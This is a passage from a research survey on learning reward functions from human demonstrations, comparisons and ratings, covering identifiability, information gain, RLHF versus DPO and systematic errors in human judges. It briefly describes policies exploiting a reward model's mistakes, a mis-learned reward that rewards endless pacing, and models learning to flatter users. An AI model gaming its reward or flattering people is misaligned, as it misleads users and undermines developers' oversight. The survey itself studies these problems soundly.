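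In this setting, comparisons have no advantage in principle if people are softmax demonstrators. The unknown constants don't matter either, because the assistant doesn't choose its prompts. They could matter in a longer conversation, where each reply affects what the user writes next. This result is the strongest theoretical support for the view that demonstrations already contain the reward, but it leaves open how many demonstrations a learner would need.

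It also limits what we can conclude about ordinary RLHF from the survival question. A rater who compares a reply that includes the question with one that doesn't will weigh the possible reactions in advance, as a demonstrator would. The candid and gentle teachers would both choose the reply with the question 73% of the time. To tell them apart, a developer would have to show raters how the conversation turned out.

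If the equivalence holds, how often people write one reply rather than another should match how often they prefer it. Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with summaries is the closest thing to a test so far in this debate. Their model trained to imitate human writers predicted raters' preferences no better than guessing. This is only weak evidence against the equivalence in practice, because the writers and raters were different people, and the model may have misjudged how likely the writers were to produce each summary.

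### When people don't follow the formula

Skalse and Abate worked out how far people can depart from the softmax formula before the learner draws the wrong conclusion. A learner that assumes a softmax demonstrator will still find the best policy as long as the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It will rank all policies correctly only if the demonstrator follows the softmax formula, although it can be wrong about β. The ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy, so developers often have to choose among imperfect ones.

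People's attitude to delay creates a further problem. The standard formula multiplies the value of a reward by the same γ for every step of delay. Many people don't discount this way. They would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait 31 days for $110 rather than 30 days for $100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that demonstrations from such people generally can't identify even the best policy.

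Comparisons depend on a formula for the person just as much. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who pay only partial attention and sometimes fall back on a default, such as picking the longer reply. If P is the observed probability of preferring A to B, its log-odds then have two parts:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = attention × (reward gap) + default

A 73% preference makes the left side of the equation equal to 1, which could come from a gap of 1 and full attention, or from a gap of 10 and a tenth of the attention. The replies might also be equally good, if a default makes the judge favour A. The paper proves that any reward function can fit the observed preferences if the defaults are unrestricted, and that more labels of the same kind don't help. Shuffling the order of the replies cancels out a habit of picking the one on the left, but a habit of picking long replies is much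 harder to separate from a real preference for detail.

Each judge's reliability may also be unknown. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows that in this case, if the judges' comparisons overlap enough to link them, the data determine the reward only up to an added constant and a multiplier. The multiplier can be negative because the paper allows for judges who consistently answer backwards. If every judge might be doing that, the learned reward could rank options in reverse. Assuming that at least one particular judge is honest would rule this out.

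The benefit of noise also depends on knowing how noisy people are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which the spread of opinion can vary from one reply to another. Comparisons then no longer determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and every spread would not change any preference. The paper adds two yes-or-no questions about each reply, asking whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people put a reply above the low threshold but only 16% put it above the high one. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reward and the spread must both be 0.5. These absolute judgements determine the scale, which unlimited comparisons could not, and they also remove the unknown constant for each prompt.

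### Acting when the reward is still uncertain

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback always reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish between rewards that the other can't. Unlimited noisy comparisons of full trajectories already settle everything that softmax demonstrations do in the same environment, so adding demonstrations wouldn't help. But error-free comparisons and softmax demonstrations do complement each other. The demonstrations show the average value of asking the survival question, and a comparison between relief and distress shows which is better.

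If the feedback still leaves some ambiguity about the reward, the assistant has to act anyway. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick any reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose keeping every reward that fits all the feedback and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across those rewards.

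In the waiting room, suppose no reaction can be worth more than 5 or less than −5. The earlier demonstrations show that x and y add up to 2, so relief could be worth anything from −3 to 5. Compared with staying silent, asking could then lose as much as 2.2, or gain as much as 4.2 if distress is somehow the good result. The cautious choice is to ask, because the assistant could miss out on more by staying silent than it could lose by asking. That seems wrong to anyone who knows that relief is better than distress.

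The demonstrations never established that, but a single error-free comparison would, even though it shows only which option is better and not by how much. It would rule out half the candidates, including every one in which staying silent loses more than 1. Asking could still lose 2.2, so the cautious choice would change from asking, which unlimited demonstrations supported, to staying silent.

Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of the best available choice the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for a given use. If the assistant has to commit to one option, the comparison lowers the uninformativeness from 2.2 to 1. A developer could use this measure to decide whether to collect more feedback before deploying the assistant.

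In a small simulation, the goal was to estimate how strongly a person called Alice preferred one way of driving along a road to another. The true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, the remaining candidate answers ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The method chose the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking a candidate arbitrarily could have doubled that error to about 1.64. The range included zero, so the feedback hadn't settled which way of driving Alice preferred.

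Planning for the worst case can make an agent too timid. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider a learner that must act in a new environment with only demonstrations to learn from. They recommend the policy that does best on average over the candidate rewards, and show that it can be found by averaging the candidates and planning with that average. In the waiting room, before the comparison, the average candidate gives relief and distress 1 point each, so the assistant asks. After the comparison, it gives 3 for relief and −1 for distress, which makes asking worth −0.6.

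This method and the cautious one therefore agree here, but both assume that no reaction is worth more than 5 or less than −5. Without some limit, the possible loss is infinite whatever the assistant does. The limit also affects the average. The usual choice treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and Lazzati and Metelli found that this makes some demonstrated policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They derive limits that avoid this bias, but those limits are still an assumption about the teacher's values that her demonstrations can't confirm.

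## How much a learner gets from a limited number of answers

In one afternoon, a nurse might write twenty replies or answer a couple of hundred comparisons, and a developer has to decide which is the better use of the time. The developer can't decide this from proofs that assume unlimited data, because two kinds of feedback that eventually lead to the same result can need very different amounts of data to reach it.

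### Counting bits

An answer chosen from N possible answers gives the learner at most log₂ N bits of information.

| Answer | Possibilities | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice of the best of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |
| Demonstration of 100 tokens | more than 10^510 | about 1,700 bits |

Picking the best of three items carries at most 1.6 bits of information, and ranking all three carries at most 2.6, because the ranking also compares the remaining two. Stanford AI Lab describes a system for teaching robots in which people rank three movements for this reason. A ranking of nine replies implies 36 pairwise comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits, because comparing A with C adds nothing if A beats B and B beats C.

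Bits also don't measure importance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a developer who picks one of N trained models conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight carries at most three. It adds that this doesn't limit how much better the chosen model can be, since one bit can be enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one. In the cancer example, one bit about false promises could matter more than a thousand bits about punctuation.

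### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Few answers reach these ceilings. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, choose a robot's questions by their expected information gain, which they write as a difference:

information gain = (learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty about the answer)

Both terms are entropies, which equal 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The last term is an average over all the rewards the learner still considers possible.

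Suppose a learner knows that replies A and B differ by one point but has no idea which is better. It can't predict the teacher's choice better than chance, so the first term is 1 bit. But with β = 1 the teacher picks the better reply only 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows her values. The comparison therefore gives the learner 0.16 bits.

In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a self-driving car has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better would cut that range exactly in half, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart. If the passenger loses one point for every mph away from the ideal speed, and β = 1, they give the right answer at most 55% of the time, and the question yields about 0.007 bits. A choice between 22 and 28 mph also splits the range at 25 mph, but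 yields about 0.76 bits, over 100 times as much.

An older method, *volume removal*, picks questions whose answers the learner can't predict and ignores whether the person can answer them. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the person the same movement twice gets the best possible score by this standard, though it gets the worst under information gain.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from a seemingly opposite intuition, that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. Whether this is right depends on why the pair is close. When two speeds are close because they are almost identical, the answer reveals almost nothing. But two replies can also be close because one is much kinder and the other much more accurate, and repeated answers about that pair show how much accuracy the teacher would give up for kindness.

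The same subtraction removes most of a demonstration's 1,700 bits. Suppose the teacher could have written reply A in 1,024 equally good wordings. Recording which one she chose takes ten bits, but even someone who knew her values perfectly couldn't predict the choice, so those ten bits appear in both terms and cancel. A demonstration can still carry far more information than a comparison, but much of it is about style. The extra bits do harm if the learner mistakes an accident of style, such as British spelling, for a preference.

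### Rare failures

The information a demonstration gives about values is mostly about good behaviour. Suppose the teacher's rewards for A and B are still 2 and 1, but the other two possible replies are much worse. One suggests a useless herbal remedy alongside treatment, and the other suggests it instead of treatment.

| Reply | Reward | How often a softmax demonstrator writes it (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
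| A | 2 | 73% |
| B | 1 | 27% |
| Remedy alongside treatment | −5 | About once in 1,500 demonstrations |
| Remedy in place of treatment | −10 | About once in 220,000 demonstrations |

A few dozen demonstrations would show that the teacher prefers A to B. To find out which herbal reply is worse, a developer could ask her to compare them, and she would choose the less bad one with probability 99.3%. With demonstrations alone, the learner has to wait until she happens to write one of the two, which takes about 1,500 demonstrations on average. That demonstration is exactly as informative as the comparison, because it will be the less bad reply with the same probability. The two kinds of data can therefore be equivalent with unlimited answers, even though demonstrations take about 1,500 times as many answers to give the same information about this pair.

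Finding out how much worse the last reply is takes more data of either kind, since the learner has to see some exceptions. Ten exceptions would take about 1,500 comparisons or 2.2 million demonstrations. Fewer comparisons are needed if the developer has another reply worth −7.5, halfway between the two. The teacher will make a mistake about once in 13 comparisons between that reply and either herbal reply, because they are closer in value. About 260 comparisons, split evenly between the two pairs, would then produce ten mistakes for each pair.

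These figures depend on the softmax formula holding for extremely rare behaviour, which nobody can check. A real nurse would probably never recommend refusing treatment, in which case no number of demonstrations would be enough. However, a comparison takes little effort only if someone already has both bad replies to show. A model that sometimes writes such replies can supply them, but no comparison will include a failure that neither the model nor the developer has come up with.

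The example is a serious problem for the view that demonstrations already contain the reward. Demonstrations may contain it in principle, but no realistic dataset would show how to rank replies that good writers almost never produce.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

Demonstrations are good at showing roughly what someone wants, and comparisons can settle particular doubts. This fits the results from Larian and colleagues' grid worlds, where demonstrations did better at first but comparisons did better in the long run. It also suggests using both, as in DemPref, a method Bıyık and colleagues developed for robots.

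DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a goal and the height of the robot's arm. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. A few demonstrations raise the probability of weights that give the demonstrated movements a high reward. The robot then asks for comparisons and updates the probabilities after each answer. It can also account for the burden of each question, such as the person's time, and stop when no remaining question is worth that burden.

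Bıyık and colleagues prove that the demonstrations should come first. The total information splits into two parts:

total = (information in the demonstrations) + (what the answers add to it)

The robot learns the same amount from the demonstrations whenever the person gives them, because it has no influence over them. It can learn more from its questions if it sees the demonstrations first, since it can then avoid asking about what it has already learned.

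This reasoning holds for a single question. When the robot asks several, it chooses each one without planning ahead, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to produce the best series. In principle, an unlucky series could do worse than one chosen without the demonstrations. In their simulations on four tasks, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

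Having a demonstration at all made a much bigger difference. The researchers measured how closely the learned weights matched those of a simulated person. A learner without a demonstration needed 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 in a simulated robot arm task to do as well as a learner given one demonstration and 10 questions. One demonstration saved between 10 and 25 questions. But with the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations in that task.

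Fifteen people also taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person tried two methods. One was inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the arm from a keyboard. The other was DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The robot then performed the task with the block in a different place. People thought DemPref did the task better and said they would rather use it again, and both differences were statistically significant.

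The researchers chose these amounts of data so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well either way. But with real people, the robot that learned only from demonstrations often gave so much weight to avoiding the block that it didn't try to reach the goal. Real demonstrations were apparently less informative than the simulated ones. Even so, people didn't find DemPref easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to work out each question.

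Those questions came from volume removal. In another study, people answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, mixed together so that nobody knew which method had produced each question. Twelve people did this with the real arm, and 15 with simulated driving and throwing tasks. In all three tasks, they found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from information gain.

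The case for starting with demonstrations depends on the learner interpreting them correctly. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps it away from a laptop, but gives little thought to how close it gets to a person. The robot may conclude that distance from people doesn't matter, and then have to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

The paper proposes checking which features the teacher controlled consistently in her demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about those features and starts afresh on the ones she neglected. It also tells her which features it is unsure about, so she can focus on them when she answers. In simulations with few questions, starting afresh on the neglected features improved on the standard approach by up to 30.8%. In a user study, starting afresh and telling teachers about the uncertain features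 each helped people convey the right reward, and the two together helped more.

### What the next label is worth

Language models need far more labels than a robot with a handful of features, and each additional label tends to be worth less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a search for the best of many replies whose rewards follow a bell curve. The best of 100 random replies is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. They prove that the improvement from M comparisons can grow no faster than roughly

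√(ln M)

Under the formula, a developer who goes from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would gain only about 25% more improvement. The researchers tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using labels from a large reward model instead of people, and it fitted much better than a straight line or a plain square root.

The improvement also depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point. A developer with few comparisons should stop training early, because beyond a certain distance the policy mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they optimized a policy too strongly against their reward model.

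The proof assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. A learner that chooses each pair based on earlier answers may do better. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a method that estimates its reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Other changes also contributed, including updating the language model as labels came in. By extrapolation, the researchers expect a thousandfold reduction in the labels needed at a scale of a million labels.

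### What a reward model can't add

RLHF seems an odd way to use scarce labels when DPO could train the policy on them directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model first can lose information about what people want but can't add any, because the reward model is trained only on the labels and the policy's new replies contain no new human judgments.

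Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and training a policy directly on the labels produce the same policy. Suppose the possible rewards are exactly the log probabilities of the possible policies. RLHF first finds the reward that makes the labels most probable, then finds the softmax policy for that reward. That policy's log probabilities equal the reward, so training directly on the labels would have found the same policy. The proof requires both stages of RLHF to find the exact optimum. A similar result holds for DPO with a starting model, if the network can represent the ideal policy.

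They prove something similar about SPIN, which treats each demonstration as better than the model's own reply. In a simplified version, each update raises the log probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's reply y′. Averaged over the model's replies, the lowering has no effect, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ p(y′) · ∇ ln p(y′) = Σ ∇p(y′) = ∇ Σ p(y′) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the rate of change as training adjusts the model. The remaining term is the SFT update. The original SPIN uses a curved loss and samples from the previous round's model, so only the first update in each round points, on average, in the same direction as SFT. Still, the result shows that comparing a demonstration with the model's own reply doesn't automatically extract anything that SFT would miss.

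### Why a judge can be easier to learn

In practice, RLHF usually beats direct training. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this difference using Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. They trained two models with DPO, starting from the same SFT model. The first learned directly from the original labels. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same labels, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second model won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often.

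The researchers then tried to explain the gap. Running ordinary DPO for twice as long didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts used with the reward model barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that the extra samples just make training easier. The reward model could also improve a model already trained with DPO on the same labels, even when all the labelled summaries came from a single model.

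Their preferred explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that good work is harder to produce than to recognise. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone walking the maze has to know the right direction at every junction. A neural network tends to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, so a limited number of labels may be enough to train a good judge but not a good producer. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that a simple judge would rate highly, whereas DPO searches among all possible policies.

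If this is right, the advantage should disappear when producing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. The reward model then improved on DPO by only about one percentage point.
- They judged full summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the words match a human-written reference. To judge by this standard, a model has to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference can simply copy it. The reward model gave no improvement.

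They also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model was nearly as good at picking summaries as one of the same size, and that larger ones did no better. One would expect this if summaries are fairly simple to judge.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one kind of task and models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve. If the gap comes from a shortage of labels, it should shrink as labels increase, but it stayed about the same across the dataset sizes the researchers tried. They think even the full dataset was too small for the gap to close.

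Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a version of the argument for a task with only two tokens. If 10 of 1,000 features affect the reward, a reward model can ignore the rest. A policy trained with DPO can't do so as easily, because its choice of first token has to allow for what is likely to follow, which involves many other features. Ignoring constants, the error from n labels is roughly 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO. The smaller figure depends on a search for the relevant features that could be very slow, and a faster method has a weaker guarantee. In an experiment with a small language model and 1,000 to 9,000 labels, the reward model's advantage grew as labels became scarcer.

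Shi and colleagues also show that DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is too limited to represent what people want but the policy isn't.

Any advantage RLHF has over DPO doesn't favour comparisons over demonstrations, because both methods learn from comparisons. Swamy and colleagues say the same argument applies to demonstrations, so a learned reward should have a similar advantage over SFT. PARED, which uses a simple eight-feature classifier, is a good example.

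Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this explanation. A DPO-trained model can also act as a judge, since its probabilities imply a reward, but it is often a worse judge than an ordinary reward model. Razin and colleagues tested whether this is because it also has to learn to produce good replies. They used a puzzle in which the model has to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The DPO-trained model told right answers from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model, but it never produced a correct route, so it evidently didn't need to learn to produce routes in order to judge them.

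The researchers' explanation is that DPO relies too heavily on particular words. They trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO-trained judge to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. Both were perfect on the original replies. When the researchers reworded the replies without changing their meaning, the ordinary reward model was still perfect, but the DPO-trained judge was right only about 2% of the time.

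This could explain the ROUGE-L result just as well as a generation–verification gap does, because relying on particular words doesn't hurt a judge when the score is based on matching words. It doesn't explain as easily why the reward model's advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries.

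## Whether people judge more reliably than they act

The case for comparisons assumes that people's choices between two replies are closer to their values than the replies they write themselves. That is plausible, and the raters in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment preferred a model's summaries to ones people had written. But people also make mistakes when they judge, and a reward model learns those too.

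### When behaviour misrepresents values

Suppose the teacher in the cancer example writes reply B, which opens with survival rates. She may not know how to write anything gentler, or she may start with figures out of habit. She may also wrongly believe that most patients want figures first.

A comparison would help if the problem is skill or habit, because she could pick reply A without writing it. It wouldn't help with the false belief, which would lead her to both write B and pick it.

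A comparison can correct a false belief only if it shows the person something they didn't know. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research on learning values from behaviour, gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they haven't heard of a shortcut. An AI system learning from this behaviour might conclude that the person enjoys something along the way. If the system showed them both routes with the journey times, they would pick the shortcut. The equivalent for the teacher would be seeing how patients reacted to each reply.

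Driving is useful for studying the gap between behaviour and preference because drivers are skilled and well practised. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive through 14 traffic situations in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car handled some of the same situations in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out steering wobbles that might have revealed it.

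On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but they thought they were choosing their own. In each of the four tests, at least 80% gave their top rating to the style they considered most like theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. During a replay of their own driving, one student thought the car left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

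A car that learned only from these students' driving would often have been too aggressive for them. But the difference was significant in only two of the four tests, and in another the students preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own. The simulator also didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel the speed.

The study doesn't show that the students drove badly by their own standards, either. Passengers have no control over the car and may reasonably want more caution than drivers do. The results may reflect this difference in roles more than any advantage of judging over acting. But the difference is a problem for demonstrations, because people who use an automated car are passengers.

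### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

If demonstrations contain mistakes, one might hope that a learner with enough data could work out which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns the person's goals into behaviour, including all their biases and limitations. The learner observes only the resulting policy:

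π = p(R)

Many combinations of p and R produce the same policy. If the teacher always opens with survival rates, for example, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- She wants to give survival rates, and she does what she wants.
- She has no goals at all, and she gives survival rates regardless.
- She wants to avoid survival rates, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.

If the learner extends the explanations to cover her whole policy, they also agree about what she would do in every other situation. In the waiting-room example, the learner could use demonstrations in a second setting to tell the candid teacher from the gentle one only because it knew how each turned goals into actions. Without that knowledge, demonstrations in new settings don't help it choose between the explanations.

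Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and they show that preferring the simplest doesn't solve the problem. The three explanations above are about as simple as possible, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account might be that she wants to comfort patients but falls back on figures when she is nervous. That account is probably longer, because it would have to specify what makes her nervous and how strongly that affects her. The researchers argue this last point informally and don't prove it.

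They do prove that any realistic account has a reversed version of about the same length, in which she wants to distress patients but her planner acts on the opposite of her goals. So we can't even tell whether she is kind or cruel by choosing the simplest account.

This argument also applies to comparisons, because answering a question is behaviour too. If she picks A over C, she may prefer A, or she may prefer C and always choose the option she likes less. The Bradley–Terry model excludes the second possibility by assuming that people pick the better item more often. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it defines what counts as a mistake and no observation can establish it.

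It is easier to assume that people's comparisons reflect their values than that their actions do. Learning from someone's driving requires assuming that they know the roads, notice the other cars and can carry out what they intend. For a comparison, they only need to understand the two options and usually pick the one they prefer. This seems to be the best reason to trust people's judgement over their performance, though the difference is a matter of degree.

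One could also ask people which of their own actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. But these judgements differ between cultures, and how people assess their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### What a judge compares

Even a careful judge may compare clips by a different standard from the one the learning method assumes. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people compare the total reward collected in each clip, which researchers call the *partial return*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best ones available.

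Suppose a robot has to deliver medicine to a ward at the east end of a corridor and loses 1 point for each step until it arrives. It takes two steps east in one clip and two steps west in another. The robot scores −2 points in both clips, so a judge who compares partial returns would pick each one half the time. But the robot ends the westward clip four steps farther from the ward than it ends the eastward one. With β = 1, a judge who compares regret would therefore prefer the eastward clip 98% of the time.

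A learner that assumes partial return will wrongly infer from this answer that the eastward clip collected 4 more points, or 2 more per step.

| | Step east | Step west |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −1 |
| One learned reward that fits | 0 | −2 |
| Another learned reward that fits | 2 | 0 |

With the reward in the second row, the robot still goes to the right ward. But if a ward at the west end needs the medicine the next day, the robot will lose 2 points for every step west and nothing for steps east. The reward in the third row fits the comparisons equally well, because the clips have the same length and only the difference in their total rewards counts. It is worse, because the robot could gain 2 points each time it stepped west and back, so it would score highest by pacing the corridor forever and never delivering anything.

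In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this mistake doesn't change the best behaviour in the original task if the learned reward is exact and gives the best action in every situation 0 points, as in the second row. This may explain why methods that assume partial return often work. In 1,080 runs on small grids, they compared using the learned values as a reward with taking the highest-valued action. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those they could predict which approach would do better from whether the agent could gain points by going in circles.

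Knox and colleagues used a game to test which model describes people better. In the game, a van collects coins, avoids sheep and drives to a destination. The researchers taught 50 people the game's rewards and collected 1,812 comparisons between short clips. The prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret was clearly better, but neither model predicted the answers very well.

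A judge who followed regret would also have some odd preferences. They would prefer a clip of someone declining a lottery ticket to a clip of someone buying the winning one, because buying a ticket is usually a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* supports this. When the researchers taught people to calculate partial return or regret, their later answers in the same game better fitted the preference model based on that quantity. In a new game, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret didn't, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out. In some settings, changing only the wording of the question shifted the answers. Developers therefore partly decide what a comparison measures when they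 write the instructions.

The two models mostly agree when a judge compares single replies to one prompt, since nothing comes after the reply. The choice between them matters more for long conversations and for agents that take many steps.

### Judges who change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each description had eight features, including time on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them.

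On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

The Bradley–Terry model can accommodate wavering over close calls, since it treats choices as less predictable when the options are nearly equal. But some people's priorities also seemed to shift. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. A Bradley–Terry network's error rate on new answers was 16 percentage points higher for the people who were least stable on both measures than for the most stable.

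Some people came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and learn from those caused by reflection, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which is which. The participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, so transplant doctors might choose more consistently.

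Scores can be even less stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In one, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. When two prompts had equivalent meanings, people's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

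These inconsistencies affected the aggregate results. People who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The effect is large, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates almost everything at 100 will look both consistent and strict, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

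It is also weaker evidence against comparisons than against scores, because people who compare two replies don't have to remember what they meant by a score of 50 last week. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two formats with practising lawyers. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, while scores from a detailed checklist matched it 54% of the time and took more than twice as long. AI graders showed the same pattern. About a third of the lawyers' comparisons still went against the intended order, although some of the answers may not have turned out as intended.

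### A bias towards agreement

Judges can also consistently make the same error. For example, people rate replies more highly when the replies take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering replies rated the replies' quality 0.38 points higher and trusted the AI more. They also became 1.08 points more convinced that they were right and 0.53 points less willing to repair a conflict.

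If users compare the replies they receive, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favor flattery. A frightened patient, for example, might prefer a reply that promises everything will turn out fine. Demonstrations may be less prone to this bias, and so more reliable than comparisons in this case, because someone who writes an example reply for another person isn't the one it flatters.

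Raters also tend to favour longer replies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found this effect consistent but modest. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. The bias is hard to remove because people sometimes have good reasons to want a longer reply. Two length corrections described in the same paper made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length mattered.

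### Which errors more data would remove

Combining more judgements improves accuracy when people make mistakes independently. If each judge had a 67% chance of picking the better reply, a majority of 25 judges would be right about 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they combined the lawyers' comparisons into a ranking for each task. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the checklist scores.

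When judges share a bias, however, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer and makes that answer look more certain. If each judge has a 60% chance of preferring a flattering reply to a truthful one, a majority of 25 judges will choose the flattering reply 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 98% of the time.

| Feedback | Errors that more of the same data would remove | Errors that would remain |
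|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Occasional slips | Lack of skill, habits and false beliefs |
| Comparisons | Slips and wavering over close calls | Shared biases, false beliefs and a wrong assumption about what people compare |
| Rankings | Slips, if different people rank the same items | The same errors as for comparisons |
| Critiques | Occasional careless remarks | Reasons that people sincerely give but that didn't influence them |

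Rankings need different people because all the comparisons that a single ranking implies come from one person in one mood.

Collecting different data can remove some of the errors in the last column. For demonstrations, *Data for IRL* recommends observing people in many contexts. Someone who follows a social norm at work but ignores it at home may not really agree with it. Using skilled demonstrators would reduce errors caused by lack of skill, but not those caused by a false belief common in their profession.

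For comparisons, a developer could look for cases where the learner's assumptions fail. If the ward in the corridor example moved to the west end, a judge who compared regret would start to prefer steps west. No fixed reward for steps east and west can explain both sets of answers, so the developer would see the learner's mistake. To reduce the bias towards agreement, the developer could ask someone with no stake in the conversation to compare the replies.

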